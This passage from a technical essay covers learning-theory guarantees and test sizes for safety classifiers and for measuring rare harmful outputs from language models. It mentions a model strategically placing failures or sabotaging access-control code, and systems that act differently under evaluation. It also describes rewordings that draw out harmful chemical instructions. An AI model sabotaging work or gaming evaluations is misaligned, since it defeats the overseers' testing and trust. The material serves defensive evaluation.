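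More data from actual use helps, but the amount needed can be very large. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, made very strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate, and also assumed that some rule in a small class makes no errors in use. Even then, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from use, and the number of labelled examples then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. This suits a scanner's makers fairly well, since customers' programs arrive every day and an analyst's time is expensive.

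### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If the scanner could recognise unfamiliar programs, it could send them to an analyst. Researchers call recognising such inputs *out-of-distribution detection*. The learner trains only on labelled familiar inputs. In use, it receives both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it has to label the familiar ones and flag the rest.

The PAC bound holds for all distributions, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper by Fang and colleagues, proves that no guarantee for out-of-distribution detection can. Detection is learnable only if the distributions and the hypothesis class meet special conditions.

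The training data contain no information about the unfamiliar inputs. Suppose some installers occur both among familiar programs and in a new program family. Whether the scanner should flag them depends on how common they are in the new family, and it cannot learn that from familiar programs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) therefore treats error-free detection as clearly impossible when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

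Without overlap, a correct boundary exists, but a learner may not be able to find it. For standard fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable in this case if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, a large enough sample contains every familiar input that isn't extremely rare, so the learner can flag whatever it has not seen. If real numbers describe the inputs, almost every new familiar input also differs from all the stored ones, so the learner has to guess how far the familiar region extends from its examples. A scanner with 100 yes/no features meets the finiteness condition, but its 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs are too many to sample in practice. Detection can also become learnable if the familiar inputs must follow one of a finite number of known distributions and a further compatibility condition holds.

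*A Closer Look* distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learning. In uniform learning, one sample size is enough to reach a given error whatever the distribution. In non-uniform learning, the necessary size depends on the distribution, which the learner doesn't know. Some detection problems are learnable only non-uniformly, so engineers writing a data specification for them know that some finite number of examples would be enough but cannot state that number in advance.

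### Attackers who alter their inputs

An attacker may take an input that the classifier handles correctly and change it until the classifier gets it wrong. In the cases discussed so far, the inputs in use also differed from the examples, but nobody had changed them in response to the classifier.

Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that resisting such changes can require much more data. They studied two clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each label, centred at opposite positions. In their model, a learner needs only one labelled example to classify ordinary points with an error below 1%. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by a small fixed amount, the number of examples any learner needs grows roughly as √d. For a small colour image described by 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55.

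The reason is that one example gives a slightly wrong estimate of every coordinate. On a random point these errors mostly cancel, but an attacker can push each coordinate in the harmful direction so that the errors add up. More examples shrink the errors. However, the result depends on the shape of the data. In a second model, where each coordinate is plus or minus one, the classifier can round every coordinate before using it. This removes small shifts, so robustness needs no additional data.

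In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that every hypothesis class with a finite VC dimension is still learnable when an attacker can alter inputs, if two conditions hold. Some rule in the class must withstand the attack, and the learner must be allowed to return a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote of several rules. For some classes with a VC dimension of 1, a learner restricted to rules in the class fails no matter how many examples it gets. Their method may need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

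Both results take the set of permitted changes as given, so a proof about small changes does not protect against a malware attacker who rewrites the whole program.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can also check whether the rules that fit its data disagree about an input, and abstain if they do. The three-feature scanner could abstain on signed programs that encrypt files in this way. In 2016 Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, listed "inductive ambiguity identification" as an open research problem. They wanted a system to detect when its training data support several incompatible rules, and to ask its users which one they mean.

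An old and probably invented story shows why ordinary questions can miss the ambiguity. An army trains a network to recognise tanks, but all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learns to detect sunshine. If it then queries people about random images of medium brightness, they answer "no tank" every time, because the images contain no tanks. The network only raises the brightness it requires before reporting a tank. A photograph of a tank under clouds, labelled "tank", would have shown that the label doesn't depend on sunshine.

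The number of examples needed to resolve the ambiguity depends on how the learner gets its inputs. For the larger scanner, which must learn what subset of 20 warning signs is on a list, the PAC bound was 1,686 random labelled examples. That bound relies on *uniform convergence*, meaning that a large sample gives a reliable estimate of the error rate of every rule in the class at once, and it applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the sample.

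*Online learning* drops the assumption about the distribution. Programs arrive one at a time in any order, including one that an attacker chooses, and the learner finds out the correct label after each answer. If it always gives the majority answer among the lists that still fit, every mistake eliminates at least half of them. With 2²⁰ lists, it makes at most 20 mistakes, however long it runs. The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, and one may be on the program that does the most damage.

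In *active learning*, the learner chooses inputs and asks for their labels before it has to act. It can learn the list of warning signs with 20 questions, the same as the number of examples it needed from a teacher, but ruling out a single dangerous input among 2²⁰ still requires asking about every input.

A filter against severe harm may have to guarantee that it never passes a dangerous input. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) quantifies the effect of such a guarantee on learning for software that checks a language model's reasoning steps. If the checker may err in either direction, a class of |H| possible checkers can be learned online with a number of mistakes proportional to log |H|. If it may never accept a faulty step, learning some classes takes at least |H| − 1 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct steps.

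A scanner that never passes a malicious program can raise many false alarms or few, depending on which rules are possible. Suppose exactly one of 2²⁰ possible programs is dangerous. The scanner then has to hold back every new program, and each false alarm clears only the program that caused it, so there can be 1,048,575 false alarms. If the rule is instead a list of warning signs, the scanner can start by treating all 20 signs as suspicious. Whenever it holds back a harmless program, it clears every sign that the program shows. Each false alarm clears at least one sign, so there are at most 20, and no malicious program gets through.

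Those learners receive a correct label after every answer. Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser showed in 2020 what a learner can achieve without such feedback, even if an attacker who fully knows the method chooses the new inputs. The learner receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled new inputs, which may have nothing in common with the training distribution. It can abstain on any of the new inputs.

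Their algorithm first trains a rule h. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs, and refuses the inputs on which they disagree. It repeats this search until no such rule remains. The target is in the class and agrees with h on nearly all the training data, so if h were still wrong about many accepted inputs, the search would find the target, or another rule that disagrees with h as much, and continue.

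With high probability, the classifier then accepts but misclassifies only a small share of new inputs, and refuses only a small share of inputs from the training distribution. Both shares are roughly √(d/n), where d is now the VC dimension. The lists of 20 signs have a VC dimension of 20, so keeping both shares near 1% takes about 200,000 labelled programs and as many unlabelled ones, ignoring constants and logarithms.

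The theorem does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the classifier refuses. If attackers send 10,000 signed programs that encrypt files, it may refuse them all. That is better than passing them, but analysts then have to examine all 10,000, and attackers who can't get malware through may still be able to overwhelm them. Besides an error requirement, such a system therefore needs a figure for how many refusals the analysts can handle.

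Abstention also fails without warning when the target is outside the hypothesis class. If the three-feature scanner may use only single-feature rules but the target is "1 or 2", only one rule fits its five examples, and that rule is wrong. With no other rule to disagree with it, the scanner passes unsigned programs that the target labels malicious instead of abstaining.

### Testing on a sample of requirements

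These guarantees concern one kind of error at a time. The makers of a product usually want many things from it, and a good average can hide a failure in one of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) address this in *Alignment via Generalization* with a framework called Aligned-PAC learning. They propose writing the intention behind a system as a large collection of specific requirements, then asking whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the system has not encountered.

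Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ). The loss function ℓ measures how badly the system does on an input, D is a distribution of inputs, and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. One requirement might be that the scanner misses at most 0.1% of signed programs that encrypt files, and another that it flags at most 2% of hobbyists' harmless programs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call these triples proxies, because each stands in for part of what the designers want.

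The requirements themselves come from a distribution T. The aim is to find a classifier or other system h that minimises the probability of violating a requirement drawn from T:

Pr over (ℓ, D, τ) from T of [ average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ ]

Ordinary PAC learning is the special case in which T contains one requirement and the average loss itself is the quantity to minimise.

This objective changes what counts as an improvement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate people. A model may get better at predicting where people steer on a wide road, which matters little, but respond worse to a rare hazard. Its average score can improve while it becomes more dangerous. With separate requirements, further progress on wide roads does not improve the objective once the wide-road requirement is satisfied. The hazard also has its own distribution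 of inputs, and its weight in T need not match how often it occurs on the road.

Their validation theorem applies after training, when h is fixed. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. To make the mathematics smoother, the theorem replaces pass or fail with the squared excess: zero if the average loss is within τ, and otherwise the square of the amount above τ. R(h; T) is the mean squared excess over all requirements in T, and R(h; T_tr) is the mean over the training requirements. The quantity of interest is the gap between them:

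G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_tr)

A large gap means that success in training overstates how well the system does on other inputs. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also meets the training requirements, since a system that fails everything has a small gap too.

To estimate the gap, draw N fresh requirements from T, test h on k new examples for each, and average the squared excesses. Then do the same with N random draws from the training requirements, again using new examples, and subtract. The estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

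N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) is 4.382. Multiplying by 8 and dividing by 0.01 gives 3,505.6, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. Testing both sets of requirements takes 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. The size of the hypothesis class does not appear in the calculation because h is already fixed and the test only measures it.

The tolerance of 0.1 covers two sources of error in each of the two averages. Drawing only 3,506 requirements adds an error of up to 0.025. Using ten examples per requirement adds up to another 0.025, because squaring a noisy estimate tends to make violations look larger than they are.

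With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, this test might not distinguish a perfect system from one that exceeds its threshold by 0.3 on every requirement, because that system's mean squared excess is only 0.09. Tightening ε to 0.01 raises the number of fresh requirements to about 350,000 and the number of examples to about 70 million.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reduce this growth with a second method, which scores most requirements coarsely and uses many examples on only a few of them to correct the coarse scores. The number of examples then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can do better in general. With the constants in their proof, though, the second method needs about four million examples at ε = 0.1, and it needs fewer examples than the simple one only when ε is below about 0.0015.

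A more useful test for deciding whether to release a system is to draw requirements at random and accept the system only if it passes all of them on the sampled examples. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with a margin of 0.1, this takes 60 requirements and 35 examples for each, or 2,100 examples in all. If the system violates more than 10% of the requirements in T by more than 0.1, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. A sound system can still fail by chance, particularly if its true loss is close to a threshold. Strict thresholds also need smaller margins, which require more examples. For a maximum miss rate of 0.1%, a margin of 0.1 would be meaningless, and under the theorem's formula, a margin of 0.001 requires about 350,000 examples per requirement.

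The framework also includes a training method. Each round trains a model, then gives more weight to the requirements that model violates before the next round begins. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it runs. If some system can meet every requirement by some margin, and each round of training succeeds, the final system satisfies all the training requirements on average. For 100 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, the proof uses more than 24,000 rounds. The theorem also does not establish how many training requirements are enough for success on unseen ones.

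All of these results depend on where T comes from. If the engineers never considered stolen signing keys, T contains no requirement about signed malware, and no number of draws will reveal the failure. Even if T includes such a requirement, the draws can miss it, just as they can miss a rare input. If one requirement in 1,000 concerns signed malware, the 60 draws have a 94% chance of missing it. The larger test would probably include that requirement, but failing it completely would raise the average by at most 0.001.

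Engineers, however, choose how much weight each requirement gets and can base the weights on a threat model, whereas the frequency of each input depends on nature and attackers. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, supports using a threat model this way. When there are many possible states and a finite sample, rare, high-loss states get too few examples, and Nayebi concludes that oversight should target safety-critical states instead of covering all states evenly. The most important requirements should probably be mandatory tests, with random draws used to look for gaps in the rest.

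Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, but acknowledge that it might overlook the same things as the system under test. An agent that adapts its requirements to the system's failures could find more failures, but the theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes the requirements are drawn independently from a fixed T.

### Claims that alignment cannot be verified

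Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that no finite body of evidence can show that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend. Großmann (2026) cites two of them in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, but grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. A classifier with fixed weights and a limited input size is a good test of how broadly these arguments apply.

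The strongest claims are that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof requires programs that can perform any computation on inputs of any length. Certifying safety across all possible finite configurations is also undecidable, so restricting the system to finite hardware does not make the general problem decidable.

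Neither argument applies to a bounded classifier. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed finite structure, although the search may take too long to be practical. The paper's further theorem concerns systems that rewrite themselves, so it doesn't apply to a classifier whose weights stay fixed, and each new version of the classifier is another fixed system to check.

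In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a verification procedure can have at most two of three properties: it never certifies a misaligned system (soundness), it never rejects an aligned one (completeness), and it runs in a reasonable time (tractability). Part of the argument is that checking properties of standard neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. This difficulty remains for a bounded classifier, but not every network is hard to check. Agarwal notes that existing tools can verify moderate-sized networks with bounded inputs.

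In the other part, on finite observation, Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of test inputs, there are two systems, one aligned and one not, that behave identically on all of them. The example is a classifier that answers 1 above a threshold θ between 0 and 1 and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. Agarwal proves that for any n test points, a sound verifier must reject an interval of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

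This proof places the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its test points. A verifier that knows the boundary is 0.05 can test that one point, which settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. The bound therefore applies to a verifier that doesn't know where the boundary is. That assumption is wrong when the target is precisely specified, but it fits many everyday tasks.

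The argument also assumes that the verifier sees only outputs. In one of Agarwal's own experiments, a tool read the weights of a small network and calculated a guaranteed lower limit on its output over a whole square of inputs. It certified squares covering up to 49% of the intended region, each containing infinitely many points. It failed on larger squares because the calculated limits were too low, not because there were too few test points.

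Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, and Gumbau Mezquita both prove that for any finite set of tests, some unsafe system passes them all. Their proofs construct a system that behaves well on the tests and badly elsewhere, so its designer must know the tests in advance. If a classifier with a billion possible inputs is safe on only the 1,000 inputs of a published test, a single secret, randomly chosen input will almost certainly expose it. But a system with only one unsafe input among the billion would probably pass secret random tests, so the argument still holds for systems that fail this rarely.

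Yao also argues that machine learning cannot be made safe because teaching a rule takes comprehensive examples, which would require already knowing the whole rule. This is true if any labelling is possible, but not for restricted classes, where 20 examples can identify one list among a million. Another of Yao's theorems states that safe networks occupy zero volume among all possible settings of the weights. A simple counterexample for bounded inputs is a network that flags every input by a wide margin. This network is useless but safe by Yao's definition, and it still flags every input after any sufficiently small change to its weights.

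*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) contains the most modest of these results and the one that applies most directly to a bounded classifier. It assumes that evaluators see behaviour in only finitely many situations, that a system may respond to signs that it is under evaluation, and that two possible systems agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. Tests of behaviour therefore cannot tell these two systems apart. Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that this is not a universal impossibility result. It does not require an infinite domain, since the two rules that fit the three-feature scanner's original data are such a pair.

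The proof depends mostly on the third assumption, which engineers can remove by restricting the hypothesis class until no such pair exists or by testing every input. Testing the scanner with 20 yes/no features on all 1,048,576 inputs takes less than two minutes at 10,000 programs a second. With 100 features, it would take about four billion billion years.

Some forms of alignment are provably learnable if the goal is a low error rate rather than certainty about every input. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a model that writes several candidate answers and a learner that must pick an acceptable one. The learner trains on sets of answers in which the acceptable ones are labeled. They define an "alignment dimension", similar to the VC dimension, and prove that learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite.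 If each answer has at least a 20% chance of being acceptable, 15 candidates are enough to include a good one 95% of the time. The theorem assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so it gives no guarantee for prompts that an attacker chooses.

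## The arithmetic of required error rates and the tests that show them

The theorems so far take the acceptable error rate as given, but engineers have to derive it from the threat model, starting with how many chances the classifier has to let the harm through.

### From a threat model to an error rate

Suppose a single missed program is a catastrophe, because it shuts down a hospital's network. Let p be the probability that the scanner misses a given malicious program, and assume that misses are independent, so that one miss makes another neither more nor less likely. The scanner catches one program with probability 1 − p and catches all of N programs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one miss is therefore

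1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Butler and Finelli derive the same formula for software such as flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A miss rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance of at least one miss over a million uses. Keeping that chance under 1% requires (1 − p)^1,000,000 to be at least 0.99, so the miss rate p can be at most about 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. When the tolerable chance is small, the required p is roughly that chance divided by the number of uses, N.

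N counts only the inputs on which a miss could cause the harm. If a scanner checks a billion programs in its lifetime but attackers send only 1,000 that could shut down a hospital, N is 1,000 and a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ is low enough. A threat model that includes 1,000 times too few attacks makes the permitted miss rate 1,000 times too high.

Civil aviation limits catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies enough hours over 30 years to have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

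### How many tests the requirement takes

If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n independent random tests produce no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, or about 3, so a classifier with a miss rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, n tests without a miss therefore support the claim that p is below 3/n, at 95% confidence.

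To show that it meets a required miss rate of 10⁻⁸, a scanner must catch 300 million malicious programs without a single miss. A scanner that only just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of doing this. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true miss rate about 28 times lower than required. If it misses one program, the test needs about 474 million programs in total, with no further misses, to support the same claim.

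At 10,000 programs a second, the scanner can process 300 million in a little over eight hours, but an analyst who spent one minute labelling each would need about 2,500 working years. If one label in 10,000 were wrong, the test set would contain 30,000 harmless programs labelled malicious, and each time the scanner correctly passed one, it would be counted as a miss. The programs must also differ in ways that matter, because 300 million slight variants of 1,000 malware families are closer to 1,000 independent tests than to 300 million.

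A precisely specified target such as primality avoids most of this work, because a program can compute each correct label. But the program that checks the answers must also be correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that trust in the software that runs the tests and evaluates the results had become a more important limit.

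Less strict requirements allow some failures. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. On 100,000 test images, 0.2% would be 200 misses, but the recogniser passes only if it misses fewer than 149, to allow for luck.

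That calculation covers only the tested conditions, here public streets in Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that the recogniser always fails in any other conditions. If 0.05% of uses fall outside the tested conditions, for instance because the car is in France, the limit on the measured miss rate drops from 0.2% to about 0.15%. With a requirement of 10⁻⁸, one such use in 100 million would take up the entire allowance.

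### False alarms and the base rate

The error requirement also needs a limit on false positives. How strict this limit must be depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are harmful. Suppose a filter checks 10 million chatbot requests a day, 100 of which seek help with a chemical weapon. It catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| Requests per day | Flagged | Passed | Total |
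|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only about 1% of the flagged requests are harmful, even though the filter correctly passes 99.9% of the harmless ones. If the reviewers can handle 500 flagged requests a day, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.004%.

By the rule of three, testing that rate takes 75,000 harmless requests without a false alarm, and the chatbot receives that many in 11 minutes. Harmful requests are so rare that collecting 300 million of them from the same traffic would take more than 8,000 years. Engineers can therefore measure false alarms on real traffic, but they must rely largely on made-up cases to measure misses.

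The operator could also send every flagged request through a second filter. If the second filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent of the first filter's, only about 100 false alarms a day remain. But both filters will probably flag a chemistry teacher's question that resembles a dangerous one, so the real number could be much higher.

### Harms that take several misses

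Independence matters even more when a harm requires several misses. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon might need ten answers from the chatbot, and the filter would have to let all of them through. Let q be the chance that the filter misses any one of these requests. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is q¹⁰, which is 10⁻²⁰ when q is 1%. If a single trick, such as an unusual way of phrasing the requests, works every time or not at all, the chance that it misses all ten is q, or 1%.

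Suppose a million people each make one attempt, and the operator wants at most a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. Each attempt can then have at most a 10⁻⁸ chance of success. If misses are independent, the miss rate q can be as high as 16%, because 0.16¹⁰ is about 10⁻⁸, and 18 tests without a miss are enough to support that rate. If one trick works every time, q must be at most 10⁻⁸, and supporting that takes 300 million tests without a miss. The required miss rate therefore depends on how strongly misses are correlated, even when the harm and the number of attackers stay the same.

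An average miss rate doesn't show which case applies. A filter that misses 1% of requests may miss a random 1% of everyone's requests, or every request from the 1% of people who know a trick. Suppose a share c of attackers has a trick that always works, and the filter misses each request from the rest independently with probability q. An attacker who needs ten answers then has a c + (1 − c)q¹⁰ chance of success. With c at 0.1% and q at 1%, this is about 0.1%, and lowering q further changes almost nothing. To reduce it, engineers would have to find and block the trick. A test for this kind of harm should therefore count how many simulated attackers get all ten answers, as well as how many single requests get through.

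Retries can invalidate the calculation even if misses are independent. With q at 16%, allowing ten tries at each step raises an attacker's chance of completing all ten steps from one in 100 million to about 14%. The threat model needs to state whether the operator bans an account after a failed attempt, and whether the attacker can open another.

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to build reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of a program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each of three versions fails independently once in a million runs, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system's probability of failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without the assumption of independence, that hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

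Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explained in a 1993 paper that this can happen even if the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 10% of hard inputs and never on easy ones. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, the chance that two given versions both fail on an input would be one in a million, but it is actually one in 10,000.

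Classifiers trained on the same data have an additional reason to fail together, because none of them saw the examples missing from that data. Testing may not reveal these joint failures. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure.

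### When something looks for the errors

The formula for N uses also assumes that nobody chooses inputs because the classifier gets them wrong. A scanner with 100 yes/no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. If it misclassifies one in 100 million, it misclassifies about 10²² inputs, and an attacker needs only one. An attacker who tries programs at random would need around 100 million attempts. One who can observe which changes bring the scanner closer to accepting a program may need far fewer, and can then send the successful program to every target, so the low average error rate no longer limits the harm.

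The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes to prove that certain kinds of training lead to honest answers with a success rate of 1 − ε. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data distribution. But the team writes that, in the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced model could strategically control where the failures fall.

A model that writes a million pieces of code and sabotages one has a failure rate of one in a million. A random failure would probably affect something unimportant, but a model that chooses where to fail can sabotage the code that controls access to everything else. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides the outcome, but it acknowledges that high-stakes uses, where one dishonest answer could be dangerous, need more robust methods. Averaging is also hard to apply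 to an action that happens only once.

Engineers can test a system against deliberate searches for its failures by hiring teams with the skills, knowledge and time that the threat model assumes attackers have, and counting how many succeed. If 30 such teams all fail, the rule of three supports the claim that fewer than 10% of similar teams would succeed. This is a much weaker claim than an error rate of 10⁻⁸, but it concerns the event that the operator is trying to prevent.

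### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software encountered these numbers decades ago. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in ten billion hours. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce a first failure.

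They also examined whether engineers could test a program, fix each bug they find, and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program with data on six bugs, the fitted trend reached the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 1.3 years. Many classifiers can also process test inputs quickly, so labels and coverage usually limit their tests before computing time does.

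Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it on the evidence. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the system must therefore first run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. Even if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of calculation gives only a 92% chance that it succeeds in the next.

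Fixing a failure also weakens the earlier evidence, because the fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long period of operation without failure. Retraining a classifier has less predictable effects than most software fixes, so a 300-million-case test of the old version may be weak evidence about the new one.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for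 the same fleet.

In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini found their basic message still valid but objected to readers who cited it for a fixed limit on what engineers can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence engineers can gather. They also distinguished evidence that a program fails rarely from evidence that it has no faults at all. This distinction is useful when N is large, because a well-founded 99% confidence that a classifier never misses keeps the chance of a catastrophe at or below 1%, however many times people use it. Such confidence would have to come mainly from proofs, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

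### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A language model's answers usually involve some randomness, so the same request can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to get more information from each test. They measure a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand before testers see any bad answers.

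Jones and colleagues rank the requests by this probability and extrapolate from the worst ones. Q(n) is the level that only one request in n exceeds, and they assume that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third gives about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000, and one more gives 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. In practice they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

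They tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts for 90,000 requests, made from a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72%. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but doesn't count other ways to give the same instructions.

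Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for a forecast about untested requests, but it is less useful to an operator whose requirement doesn't allow that much error. The method also assumes that requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues state both limits, and they checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

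In a later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once with its most likely words, but with 10,000 random answers per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The results also suggest that small changes in wording matter a great deal. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 0.15%, about 300 million times higher.

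Angell and colleagues obtained such estimates with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for the change. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as one thousandth of an answer. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. The method requires access to the model's parameters and an automatic judge of harm, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and repeatedly shift their sampling toward half-written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

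### Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a language model produce a particular token (a word or word fragment) next. They used three small models and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To learn the true values, they ran each model on about four billion random inputs. They allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

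One group of methods uses importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the token. The other group, activation extrapolation, needs no triggering input. Its better method records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into over four billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

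Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue activation extrapolation, because a search can miss triggering inputs that are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from an output to an input. Estimating the probability of a given output is still easy, because hash outputs behave like random numbers.

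The experiments covered single tokens and inputs whose tokens were drawn independently, which are very different from a conversation with an attacker. The methods also need a formal description of the input distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest making that distribution wide enough to give every possible input a nonzero probability, so that an estimate could show whether a model would ever do something catastrophic. The probabilities to estimate would then be extremely small.

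Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and found that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which is the most dangerous answer for a safety check. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as eight steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of 10⁻⁸. It was generally more accurate when they penalised both kinds of error about equally, but the extrapolation method did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. An operator guarding against a catastrophe would probably choose the method that tends to overestimate.

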